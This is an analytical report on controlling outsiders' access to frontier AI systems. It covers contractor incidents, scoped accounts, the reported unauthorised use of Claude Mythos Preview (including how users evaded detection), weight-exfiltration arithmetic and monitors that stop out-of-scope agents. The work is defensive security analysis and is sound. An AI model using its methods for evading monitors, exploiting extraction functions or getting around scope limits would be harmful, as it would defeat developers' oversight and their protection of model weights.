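If all three are true, an outsider's access should stay fairly close to what the work requires. The access may still be unsafe, because someone with a real task may be dishonest or may be using another person's name. Three cases from outside the frontier AI companies challenge different parts of the argument. None involved a sponsor in the exact sense used here, so they test only the assumptions behind the role.

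### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. The department restricts who may handle its sensitive data, so Microsoft had the engineers work through Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts. An engineer filed a ticket, met an escort on a video call and sent the commands, and the escort entered them into the government's system.

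Many escorts reportedly couldn't judge what they were entering. ProPublica described some as former military personnel with little coding experience, and found a job advertisement offering pay from $18 an hour. One escort said they couldn't tell whether the engineers' work was malicious. A team of about 50 escorts at one staffing contractor handled hundreds of these exchanges a month.

Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors worked in line with US government requirements, that the engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that escorts received training. It also said it had an internal process for reviewing requests. Within days it said that engineers in China would no longer provide technical assistance for the department's cloud systems, and the defence secretary ordered a review. ProPublica, which relied partly on anonymous sources, described a security risk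 but reported no known theft through this route.

The case weakens the claim that a named person knows what the outsider needs. The escort was a named person with a clearance and the power to refuse, but could not tell a repair from a backdoor. A sponsor can be in the same position. A member of the data team can probably explain every permission that the loader engineer has, while a vice-president who sponsors all 50 of a vendor's engineers probably can't. A company can test this by asking the sponsor what each permission is for, and can find another sponsor if they don't know.

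FedRAMP now requires cloud companies to document any nationality requirements for each type of account, or state that there are none. FedRAMP's page doesn't link this requirement to the Microsoft case. Customers would learn from the documentation who may hold an account, but it wouldn't help an escort understand a command.

### North Korean workers under false names

North Korean IT workers have got remote jobs at Western companies by using stolen or invented identities. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges over one scheme that had allegedly used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. Accomplices in the United States received the companies' laptops and kept them running, so that workers abroad could log in and appear to be at an American address. Prosecutors put the victims' costs, including legal fees and network repairs,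 at $3 million or more. In one case the workers allegedly accessed files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

In 2024, KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' employees in security, reported that it had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team who was using a stolen identity. The applicant sat through four video interviews and passed the background check because the identity belonged to a real American with a clean record. KnowBe4 sent out a laptop, and at 9:55 p.m. on 15 July its security software detected suspicious activity on it. The security team had contained the device by about 10:20. KnowBe4 said that the worker had gained no illegal access and taken no data.

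The hiring team had a real need and knew exactly what it was, but it was wrong about who it was hiring. A sponsor's knowledge of the work therefore can't replace an identity check. Regular contact may not help much, since the same impostor can turn up to every call. Some of these impostors also do the job they were hired for, which gives a sponsor a reason to keep renewing their access.

Appearing in person and passing a biometric comparison, as FIPS 201 requires, would make the fraud much harder, though an accomplice might still attend and then hand over the login. With contract work, the vendor usually does the hiring, so the developer's sponsor may be confirming only that the vendor says it checked the worker's identity. It seems reasonable for the developer to repeat the check itself for workers who need access to checkpoints or production training jobs. Repeating it for thousands of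 gig workers who see only a task page would be expensive and add very little protection.

### Coinbase's bribed support staff

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed a group of overseas support workers to copy customer data. The criminals wanted to use the data to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. According to a filing with the state of Maine, the breach affected 69,461 people, began on 26 December 2024 and was discovered 136 days later, on 11 May 2025. The data included names, addresses, images of identity documents and the last four digits of social security numbers.

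Coinbase said that the thieves had not taken any passwords, private keys or customer funds. It refused to pay a $20 million ransom and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. It promised to reimburse customers whom the criminals had tricked, and estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million, or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 per affected person. Reuters later reported that at least part of the breach involved an employee of the outsourcing firm TaskUs in India, who had photographed her work computer with a phone. TaskUs said it had dismissed two people for illegally accessing a client's information, and that it believed they had been recruited as part of a wider criminal campaign. Coinbase said it had cut ties with the staff involved and tightened its controls.

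These support workers still needed customer records to do their jobs, so a sponsor who asked only whether the need continued would have renewed their access every month. The sponsor also has weaker reasons to check than the argument implies. The manager of a support operation benefits when customers get quick answers, while most of the harm from a theft falls on other people. And a manager responsible for several hundred agents at another company, in another country, is unlikely to hear that someone has offered one of them a bribe.

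Coinbase's security monitoring did better. The company told regulators that in the months before the ransom demand it had independently detected staff accessing data without a business need, and had dismissed them. It concluded that the incidents belonged to a single campaign only after the demand. A sponsor for the whole vendor might have helped connect them, because several dismissals for the same offence at one supplier should prompt questions about the supplier. This is a reason to have a sponsor for the vendor as well as one for each worker with sensitive access.

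All three cases involved work that was still going on, so they provide no evidence about whether sponsors notice when work ends. The claim that they do is plausible for a six-week repair that the sponsor is waiting for. It is less plausible for a rolling service in which workers come and go, because the service looks the same to the sponsor after one of them leaves, so someone at the vendor has to report the departure.

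### What the contract adds

Control PS-7 in NIST's catalogue covers personnel from outside the organisation. As FedRAMP reproduces it, the control requires the organisation to set and document security requirements for its external providers, make the providers comply, and monitor whether they do. Providers must also notify the organisation when they transfer or dismiss anyone who has its credentials or badges, or privileges on its systems. The organisation sets the deadline for this notice.

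That deadline can matter as much as the renewal interval. Suppose the contract gives a vendor five working days to notify the developer, and the worker belongs to a subcontractor that has five working days to tell the vendor. The developer may not hear for two weeks, about the average delay under monthly renewal with no notice. A 24-hour deadline is easy to write into a contract, but the developer then needs someone, most obviously the sponsor, to receive the notice and act on it.

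Hurel and colleagues set out how developers and evaluators might divide such work. For each of seven risks, they list technical, procedural and contractual controls and say who is responsible for each type, which makes 21 entries. The developer alone is responsible for eight of these, which are the seven technical entries and the procedural controls against capability reconstruction. The other 13 are joint, and none fall to the evaluator alone.

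The division is sensible, since only the developer can set an account to expire and only the evaluator can say which of its staff have left. But the framework makes both organisations responsible for joint tasks, such as termination checklists and offboarding, without specifying who in each should do them, so each organisation could wait for the other. The framework has no sponsor role. Naming a sponsor at the developer and a counterpart at the evaluator would give each joint task two people who know they are responsible for it.

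The taskforce's contractual controls include several terms that an expiry date or a sponsor can't supply:

- Alongside the time-bound clause, a separate term covers the identification of dormant evaluation accounts. The evaluator knows which of its people have stopped working on a test, so it can help to find accounts that the developer has missed.
- Breach notice requires the outside firm to report an intrusion. A developer can't cancel stolen credentials that it doesn't know about, and after something like the Mercor breach several customers need the news at the same time. The clause works only if the firm discovers the intrusion, so the taskforce also proposes a compulsory assessment of an evaluator's security before access begins.
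- Data destruction covers copies that remain after the accounts close. The developer usually has to accept the firm's word that it has deleted them, including from backups.

Deleting data can also conflict with good testing. An evaluator that deletes every transcript will struggle to defend its findings if the developer disputes them a year later. The taskforce asks evaluators to have policies for the secure storage and retention of transcripts, which implies that some will be kept. The two sides could agree in advance which records to keep, or leave the records on the developer's servers with a guarantee that the evaluator can consult them. Without that guarantee, the company under evaluation would control the evidence about its own model.

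The terms also protect evaluators. Hurel and colleagues pair liability waivers or safe-harbour provisions for good-faith research with a duty to tell the developer about dangerous dual-use capabilities within an agreed number of hours. Without a waiver or safe harbour, an evaluator might reasonably worry that reporting how it got past a safeguard would lead to a legal claim.

The taskforce's list omits subcontractors, perhaps because it focuses on evaluators, which tend to do their own testing. Data vendors and outsourcing firms, however, often pass work on. A developer's contract binds the firm that signed it, and a subcontractor owes the developer nothing without a further agreement. The contract can require the vendor to get the developer's consent before bringing in another firm and to impose the same terms on that firm, including the notice deadlines. It can also require a list of every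 person who will hold an account, which the sponsor can compare with the people who log in.

Contract terms work mostly through the threat of losing business or paying damages. That threat is real for a large supplier that wants its contract renewed. It is much weaker for a small labelling firm that couldn't pay for a loss on the scale of Coinbase's, and it doesn't deter a worker who gave a false name. With outsiders like these, the developer has to rely more on limiting what their accounts can access.

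## Scoped accounts: limiting what an outsider can do

A scoped account should reach only what its task needs, a principle security engineers call least privilege. Hurel and colleagues list it among the principles behind their controls, alongside need-to-know and data minimisation. To apply it, the developer has to work out what each task needs, which takes at least six separate decisions.

### Six limits on one account

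| Limit | A narrow setting | What a broad setting allows |
|---|---|---|
| System | One evaluation server | Use of the storage, code and training jobs next to it |
| Model version | One named checkpoint, with stated filters on or off | Use of every unreleased model on the same server |
| Action | Query only | Reading logs, changing the model, exporting files |
| Device and network | One laptop, on the vendor's network | Logging in from any computer in the world |
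| Rate | 6,000 queries a day | Collecting enough answers to train a replica |
| Purpose | One test plan | Private curiosity, or work for another customer |

The action limit controls whether someone can query the model, read files or logs, write (change something), or export (copy something out of the system). A ban on exporting stops someone who is allowed to read files from downloading a million of them in an afternoon.

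An account's rate limit should be based on the work the account is for. A test with 1,000 questions, each asked 50 times, needs 50,000 queries, or 5,000 a day over ten working days. A daily cap of 6,000 leaves some room for failed runs.

An account that looks only slightly too broad in each respect can be very broad overall. If it covers twice as many systems, model versions, actions and devices as its task needs, it allows 2⁴ = 16 times as many combinations. The number of combinations doesn't measure harm, however, since permission to export one checkpoint is far worse than permission to query a hundred public models.

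### Roles, attributes and one permission in plain words

Companies mostly write these limits in one of two ways. Under role-based rules, an administrator defines a role such as "evaluator", attaches permissions to it and assigns people to it. These rules are easy to run and check, but everyone in the role gets every permission that any of them needs. If 12 evaluators each test a different model, a shared role gives all 12 access to all 12 models, which makes 144 pairs of evaluator and model when the work needs only 12. The administrator could make a narrower role for each combination of system, model and action, but five systems, 12 models and four actions would require up to 240 roles.

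Under attribute-based rules, the system checks facts about each request, such as the person's project, the model's project, the device and the time. A single rule that lets evaluators query only models with their own project label gives each of the 12 evaluators access to the right model. This works only if somebody applies the labels correctly and the system refuses access to any model that has no label yet. Many companies would probably want both methods, using roles to set broad permissions and attributes to refine them.

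A permission for an evaluator might read as follows in plain words:

> An evaluator assigned to Project 12 may use the evaluation server to send text queries to checkpoint C with its output filter off, and may read the answers and the logs of that test. The evaluator must use the laptop issued for the project, on the testing firm's network. Access runs from 16 March until 6 p.m. on 27 March, with a limit of 6,000 queries a day, and the system blocks everything else.

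Software can check all of this except purpose. It can confirm that the evaluator belongs to Project 12, but not that a particular question has anything to do with the project. The final sentence matters because, without it, every evaluator can access a new model placed on the evaluation server until somebody remembers to forbid it.

### Limits in software and limits on paper

Like an end date, a scope that appears only in a contract doesn't restrict what the account can do. If a contract limits an evaluator to assigned models but the server accepts queries to any model, the evaluator can still query the others. A server that checks the assignment will reject those queries with an error message.

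Some limits only appear to be enforced. A menu may show an evaluator only one model while the server would still answer requests for the others. Leaving an address unpublished doesn't restrict access either, since people can guess it or hear it from a colleague. Hurel and colleagues put a model's name at AL1, the lowest level of evaluator access, which is reasonable because so many people need to know it, but that also makes the name unsuitable as a password.

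The developer can find such gaps with fairly little effort by logging in with the outsider's account before handing it over and trying things the rules forbid. Contract terms are still necessary for whatever the server can't detect, such as the purpose of a query or what the evaluator does with the answers.

### Separate environments

Somebody will eventually write an account rule wrongly. If outsiders work in a separate environment, a set of machines with its own logins and no network route to the rest of the company, one wrong rule exposes only what is inside it. If one account rule in 50 would mistakenly admit an outsider to a restricted model, one network barrier in 50 has a gap, and the mistakes are independent, an outsider can reach the model in one case in 2,500. The real rate is likely to be higher, because the same engineer may have set up both the rule and the barrier from the same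 faulty template.

Environments can also contain errors. The four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) all happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

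Where the developer draws the boundary also matters. A vendor environment keeps the vendor's workers out of the developer's internal network, but it does not keep them out of each other's projects or away from a restricted model that the developer has made available inside that environment.

### What Bloomberg reported about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave the model to a limited group of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, so that they could repair their own systems first.

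On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces the story's account of how the group got in. Members of the forum, a Discord channel, look for information about unreleased models. One person had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through a company they had done contract work for. The group combined this access with an educated guess about the new model's location, based on the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. Details of that format had reportedly come out in the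 breach at Mercor. The source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, and had avoided cybersecurity prompts and built things like simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

The evidence that the group used Mythos Preview is fairly good, because Bloomberg saw a demonstration. The claims about how the group got in and its harmless intentions seem to rest mainly on the source's word. Bloomberg's wording suggests the source was the contractor, who had an obvious interest in presenting the group as curious rather than malicious.

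Some later reports described Mercor's role more definitely than Bloomberg did. Tom's Hardware wrote that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor", but Bloomberg's source said only that Mercor's data helped the group guess a location.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic first said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". On 22 April it told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it had so far detected no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems. People familiar with the matter told Techopedia that the activity appeared to involve an external development platform, not the API that serves Anthropic's customers.

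Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report describes an outside tip that reached Anthropic in April. The company then confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, which was running without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day.

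This is probably the incident Bloomberg reported, since the month, the model and the vendor setting match, but the details differ. Bloomberg described one contractor who had a genuine permission and guessed a location, while the risk report describes several contractors, a flaw and an API key. Both accounts could describe the same events if the permission got a contractor onto the platform and the flaw gave them further access.

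In both accounts, people sent prompts to the model and got answers until Anthropic closed the route. Neither account involves the theft of weights. The risk report also says that nobody reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

### Which control would have stopped it

On Bloomberg's account, the contractor's permission was apparently valid and current, so an expiry date would have done little to prevent the misuse. Under monthly renewal, a contractor's access would have had an average of 15 days left when the model launched, about as long as the misuse lasted. If the renewal date had come sooner, the sponsor would have had good reason to approve it, because the evaluation work was real. But Bloomberg wrote that the person had "performed contract work", which doesn't show whether the work was still going on. If it had ended, an end date would have closed that particular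 route.

Short-lived keys wouldn't have helped much either, if the risk report's account is right. The flaw was there for weeks, so contractors whose keys expired after an hour could have used it again to get new ones.

A sponsor could have confirmed that the contractor needed to evaluate models, but would not normally know which models the contractor was querying. A weekly list of the models each account had used might have helped, if it also covered API keys.

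No rule limited which model versions an account could query. If an account can query only the models named in its current assignment, and the server checks this on every request, it will refuse a user who correctly guesses another model's location. If the risk report's version of events is right, the same rule must apply to keys. A labelling platform's key should work only for the models used in that platform's projects, whoever gets hold of it. With these limits, the contractors could still have misused those models, but not Mythos Preview.

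A device rule could have kept the other forum members from using the contractor's login on their own computers, but the contractor could still have typed in prompts for them.

The separation between the vendor environment and Anthropic's internal systems seems to have worked. A properly separated environment is a technical control, although The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* blames the practice of restricting models through vendor environments "rather than technical controls". But Mythos Preview was in the vendor environment, so the separation did not protect it. If no vendor had work to do on the model, the simplest fix was to keep it off the vendors' platforms. If one did, that project needed its own environment.

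### Noticing use outside the scope

A narrow scope also makes misuse easier to detect, because a monitor can compare each query with the account's assignment. That check would flag the first request to Mythos Preview regardless of its content, while a monitor for dangerous prompts is unlikely to flag someone building a simple website.

Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic took 90 minutes to contain the exposure once it knew, so almost all of the delay was in detection. Anthropic found out only because an outsider tipped it off.

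Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), took the lack of detection as a sign that Anthropic was holding Mythos back because it lacked computing capacity, not because the model was dangerous. He argued that going without excellent anomaly detection would be "wildly irresponsible" if the model were as dangerous as the marketing implied. His criticism of the monitoring is fair, but it doesn't show why Anthropic held the model back, since a company can be careless about its vendors even when its model is dangerous.

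The leak of Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly ran through a contractor who evaluated models, not through one of the 40 or so companies that Anthropic had chosen, so a shorter customer list wouldn't have closed that route. More users do mean more chances of a leak. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought one was bound to happen, and told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, that thousands of people probably had access across the chosen companies.

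### When the research changes direction

Evaluators reasonably object to narrow scopes because nobody can list in advance what open-ended research will need. An evaluator who sees a model behave oddly may next want log-probabilities, and then an earlier checkpoint. Hurel and colleagues quote Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager, who studied what researchers want from model access and found "little clarity regarding the functionality that would be most useful". Hurel and colleagues also report that developers' caution has already limited where and how independent researchers can run meaningful tests.

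The usual approach is to start with narrow access and widen it on request. An evaluator, for example, starts with permission to query one checkpoint and asks for more when a result justifies it. An approver grants the new permission for a few days, and the system records who asked and why.

Extending an evaluator's access on request works only if the company answers quickly. Suppose an evaluator has ten working days and makes four requests, each of which holds up the work. If each answer takes a day, the evaluator loses 40% of the testing time. If each takes two hours of an eight-hour day, the loss is 10%. The company and the evaluator can save more time by agreeing on likely extensions beforehand, so that the evaluator can get log-probabilities, for example, by sending a message instead of negotiating again.

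A slow or hostile developer could use the same procedure to steer the test, because it sees every new line of inquiry and can refuse any it finds inconvenient. This would be harder to hide if the evaluator could publish a list of refused requests with the sensitive details removed.

Even in open-ended research, where an evaluator may not know which signals they will want to inspect, both sides can usually agree on day one that the work doesn't need customer data or another team's unreleased model. METR's staff inside Anthropic have a similar arrangement, with broad access and a few named exclusions. This suits six known people on company hardware, but it would suit a labelling platform with thousands of workers very badly. The access those workers need is also easier to predict, because the vendor assigns their work in advance.

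### Programs and AI agents that use a contractor's access

Programs use much of a contractor's access. A service account is an account for a program, such as one that runs tests every night. An API key lets a program call a model without anyone logging in. An AI agent, which is a model that can use tools, may spend hours reading files, writing code and starting jobs on a contractor's behalf.

An AI agent is easy to set up under the contractor's own login, but the logs then show one name for everything, so an investigator can't tell whether the contractor or the agent deleted a file. The sponsor also can't shut down a misbehaving agent without locking out the contractor. The agent inherits permissions it doesn't need, which is riskier than with an ordinary script because an agent chooses its own steps and may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document it reads.

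Each program therefore needs its own identity, scope and end date. Its permissions should be the overlap between what the contractor may do and what the program's task needs, and it should expire no later than the contractor's account. The engineer repairing the data loader would then have three identities:

- The engineer's personal account can edit the loader's code and start test jobs until the end of week six.
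- The nightly test has a service account that can read the loader's code and run one job on made-up data. It can't edit anything.
- The coding agent can propose changes to the loader on a separate copy of the code, and loses access when the engineer closes the task. It can't create keys or start other agents.

The rate limit also needs to be reconsidered for agents, because a cap that no human would ever reach can be worth setting for an agent. A person who opens a file every two minutes reads 240 in an eight-hour day, while an agent that opens one every second reads 86,400 in 24 hours, or 360 times as many.

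Anthropic said in August 2026 that its internal use of agents had grown to a scale that traditional access and monitoring approaches "weren't built for". It reported that it had cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data. It also said that its internal services now had to verify each other's identity before communicating. It didn't say how many accounts lost standing access, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the cut made.

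For partners that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic wants API keys kept outside the test environment. One way is to put a small program that adds the key to each request between the model and the API. An agent inside the environment can then send queries but can't read the key. The published practices don't cover how long a key should last.

Anthropic also asks these partners to include instructions in each prompt stating which targets and actions are in scope. The agent can still violate these instructions, much as a person can break a contract, so Anthropic asks for a sealed network and a live monitor that ends the run if the agent goes out of scope.

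A developer can apply these controls to the agents it knows about. It is harder to catch a vendor's worker who quietly gives their own login to an agent to finish tasks faster. The requests come from a valid account on an approved laptop, so an unusual request rate may be the only sign. The contract can require vendors to declare their agents, and developers can make compliance easier by issuing an agent account on the day a vendor asks for one.

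## Access to model weights

The harm from most kinds of access grows with time. An outsider who can query a restricted model for two weeks can do roughly twice as much damage as one who can query it for a week. With weights, the harm jumps when someone finishes copying them, because a partial copy is probably of little use and a complete one gives the thief the whole model permanently. If copying takes two hours, a two-hour access window is about as dangerous as a 90-day one.

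Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights otherwise needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

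### Two models that leaked

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case under a licence that prohibited commercial use. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. People were soon sharing them, and Meta couldn't stop it. The leaker was presumably an approved researcher or someone who had got the weights from one.

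Meta had chosen who got access and for what purpose, but neither choice limited what researchers could do with the files after downloading them. An expiry date would only have stopped researchers from downloading them again. A sponsor could have confirmed that each applicant had a real project, but most probably did. Meta could have prevented this leak by keeping the weights on its own servers, though researchers would then have had much less freedom to study and change the models.

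RAND describes one known case, "and arguably two", in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly. The second involved the French company Mistral, whose chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model. Neither leak required a break-in, because the developer had already given the files to outsiders.

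### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and US national security personnel. From these interviews they developed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which other work on AI security has since adopted. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and has a list of the minimum measures the system would need. RAND offers the lists as rough benchmarks, not a formal standard.

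| Level | Attackers to stop | Who may reach the weights | Measures against insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees, with a log of access | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | None specifically; insiders are outside the threat model |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Up to 100 people through tools with limited output, 50 on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies | Background checks for all employees, and screening every six months for those with access |
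| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | No third parties | A reliability programme like the one for US nuclear weapons staff, and occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody alone, even with authorisation | Physical protection for people who handle sensitive material |

Each level includes everything below it, so the limits of 100, 50 and 20 people also apply at SL4 and SL5.

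For contractors, the biggest change comes between SL2 and SL3. At SL3, nobody has persistent access, and people have to renew their permissions periodically. RAND also rules out access to the weights by any third-party service at this level, but it allows a developer to store them on a dedicated cloud network, so it presumably means that an outside service may host the weights but not read them.

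RAND doesn't specify whether its limit of 50 people applies at any one time or in total. If a company gave a different 50 people access each week, 2,600 people would have access over a year, but never more than 50 at once. A company that grants short-term access should therefore also limit the total number of people who receive it.

RAND's experts estimated a 60–80% chance that a crime syndicate could bribe or persuade somebody inside a given organisation to help, against at most 20% for an amateur. They gave a syndicate at most a 20% chance of getting its own trained candidate hired, but gave a state's top-priority operation more than 80%. These figures are rounded averages of opinions, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. Still, bribery has worked on contractors at Coinbase's outsourcing firm.

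The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that better tools could reduce this disagreement, because having many users is less worrying if few of them can copy the weights.

### Using weights without being able to copy them

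At SL3, even authorised users reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND describes three options:

- Approved functions. The security team certifies a small set of operations. To fine-tune a model, for example, a researcher could send inputs and get back the results of its last layer, then send back corrections for the system to apply.
- Free use with limited output. A researcher can run any code on a secure server, but only a trickle of data can leave it. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour.
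- An isolated room. Engineers can do what they like with the weights on a machine that has no outside connections, and nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

Approved functions need care because even one that looks harmless can let an engineer extract the weights. If a function returns one chosen weight, an engineer can call it repeatedly until they have all of them. In a less obvious example from RAND, an engineer who can run the model with any loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and see the result can also extract the weights.

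The choice of interface probably matters more than the length of the grant, because a contractor who can use only well-designed approved functions for a year is less dangerous than one who can read the weight files for an afternoon. But limiting access this way would require changes to a lot of existing software. RAND notes that many current workflows, including popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's internals, give the user full access to the weights and so meet none of the three conditions.

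### Anthropic's two-party control

In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) set out plans to remove persistent, high-privilege access to its weights and grant temporary access instead. The system it then built appears in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which covers the safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's own label for a set of protections and doesn't correspond to RAND's SL3. An employee who needs the weights goes through five steps:

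1. The employee authenticates with a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough.
2. The employee gives a justification.
3. A second person authorises the request when the employee makes it. An approval from last month doesn't count.
4. The system grants permission for a limited period.
5. The permission times out automatically.

Anthropic intends the control to make it less likely that an attacker who takes over one account can reach the weights. The control also makes monitoring easier, because security staff have fewer periods of access to watch.

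The protection from an approval requirement depends partly on how many people can approve a request. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 2% chance of taking over any given account, independently of the others. They have a 0.04% chance of controlling both a particular requester and a particular approver. But if any of 30 colleagues can approve, the chance that they control at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The chance that they control both the requester and an approver rises to about 0.9%, more than 20 times as high. A small group of approvers is safer, although requests will take longer when none of them is available.

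When access to the weights requires a second person's approval, that person may see only the request and not the work that follows. An engineer who gets approval to fix a loading error can then copy the weights without failing any check. Two dishonest employees can also approve each other's requests.

OpenAI described a similar system in 2024, in which more than one person approves access to weights and grants of access can expire automatically. Multi-party approval and temporary access seem to be fairly common ideas among leading developers, though outsiders can't easily check how consistently the companies use them.

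### What Anthropic asks of third parties

Anthropic describes its two-party control as a rule for "any employee". It doesn't explain whether a contract engineer can request access or whether an employee has to do so on the engineer's behalf. Requiring an employee to make the request would be safer if the employee also did the work, but would add little if the employee just passed on the access.

When its models run in another company's environment, Anthropic requires that company to have equivalent security controls. These include multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, role-based access, checks that nobody has altered the software, logical separation, protection against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests and approval of access to model deployments.

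The list doesn't mention automatic timeouts or limits on outgoing data. The word "equivalent" may cover them, and Anthropic's contracts could well be more specific. Still, under the published list alone, a partner could require approval for access and then leave that access open indefinitely. A developer can avoid this by writing a maximum duration into the contract and asking the partner for logs showing when each grant ended.

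### How much can leave in one window

Weights are large, which gives the developer an advantage. An egress limit slows down any transfer out of the secure environment, so that a thief needs more time and security staff have longer to notice. The number of access windows that a thief needs is

*n* = *S* / (*r* × *t*), rounded up,

where *S* is the size of the weights, *r* is the maximum transfer rate and *t* is the length of a window.

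Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, a common speed for an office network, copying them takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, which fits within a four-hour access window. At ten megabits per second, a thief could copy only 18 gigabytes, or 1.8% of the model, in four hours and would need 56 windows to copy all of it. With one window each working day, that would take about 11 weeks.

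A thief may not need the full terabyte, however. RAND points out that models can still perform decently when each weight takes up only four bits, so a thief could copy a rounded version. Many models also consist of parts called experts, only some of which work on any given piece of text, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the illustration changes as follows:

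| What the thief copies | Size | Four-hour windows at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights, unchanged | 1,000 GB | 56 |
| All the weights, at four bits each | 250 GB | 14 |
| A quarter of the weights, at four bits each | 62.5 GB | 4 |

A smaller model is harder to protect this way. The largest LLaMA model would fill about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 32.5 gigabytes at four bits, so a thief could take the four-bit version in two windows. RAND acknowledges that limiting the transfer rate may become impractical if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

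Rate limits and timeouts therefore do little against a patient thief unless the system also tracks the total data sent out over time. RAND gives the example of a cumulative limit of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. For the one-terabyte model, that is less than 10 gigabytes, and a thief copying at ten megabits per second would hit the limit within about 2.2 hours of the start of the first window.

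A limit on data exports needs to cover the total across all accounts. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each get a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 250 months, or nearly 21 years, to take a 250-gigabyte four-bit copy of the weights. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months. RAND recommends leaving a large margin by assuming that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file.

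Some experts thought limits on output were extremely useful and had little effect on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Some legitimate tasks, such as setting up a new data centre, require a full copy of the weights. For these, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy.

In May 2025 Anthropic called its egress controls preliminary and gave no figure for the limit. It expected "over time" to reach rates low enough to make theft before detection very difficult, and thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Setting the limits had already helped by forcing it to work out how data was leaving its systems.

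### People who can request access

Under its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic promises a high level of protection against most attackers who try to steal model weights, including criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. In a footnote, however, Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders". The term covers employees who have standing access to "systems that process model weights" or who "can request time-limited access" to them.

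Under this definition, replacing standing access with temporary access doesn't remove anyone from the excluded group. Suppose 200 employees have standing access to the weights, and a new system requires them to request it, so that only six have access at a typical moment. Someone who steals a random employee's login now has a 3% chance of finding access open, down from 100%. But all 200 employees can still request access, so under its standard, Anthropic doesn't commit to protecting the weights against any of them.

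A timeout only determines when an employee has to request access again, and estimates of how long it takes to copy the weights out show that a dishonest employee may need little time. Requiring a second person's approval, limiting outgoing data and keeping logs all make theft harder while access is open.

The definitions are also unclear. Anthropic defines basic insiders, whom the standard does cover, as people without persistent or time-limited access. An employee who could request access but hasn't done so fits both definitions. The phrase "systems that process model weights" could include an inference server (a machine that runs the model for users), so an engineer who maintains the server might count as having access even without permission to read the weights on it.

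### The criticism of the exclusion

According to Anthropic, its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025, when a "minor revision" excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections about a week later.

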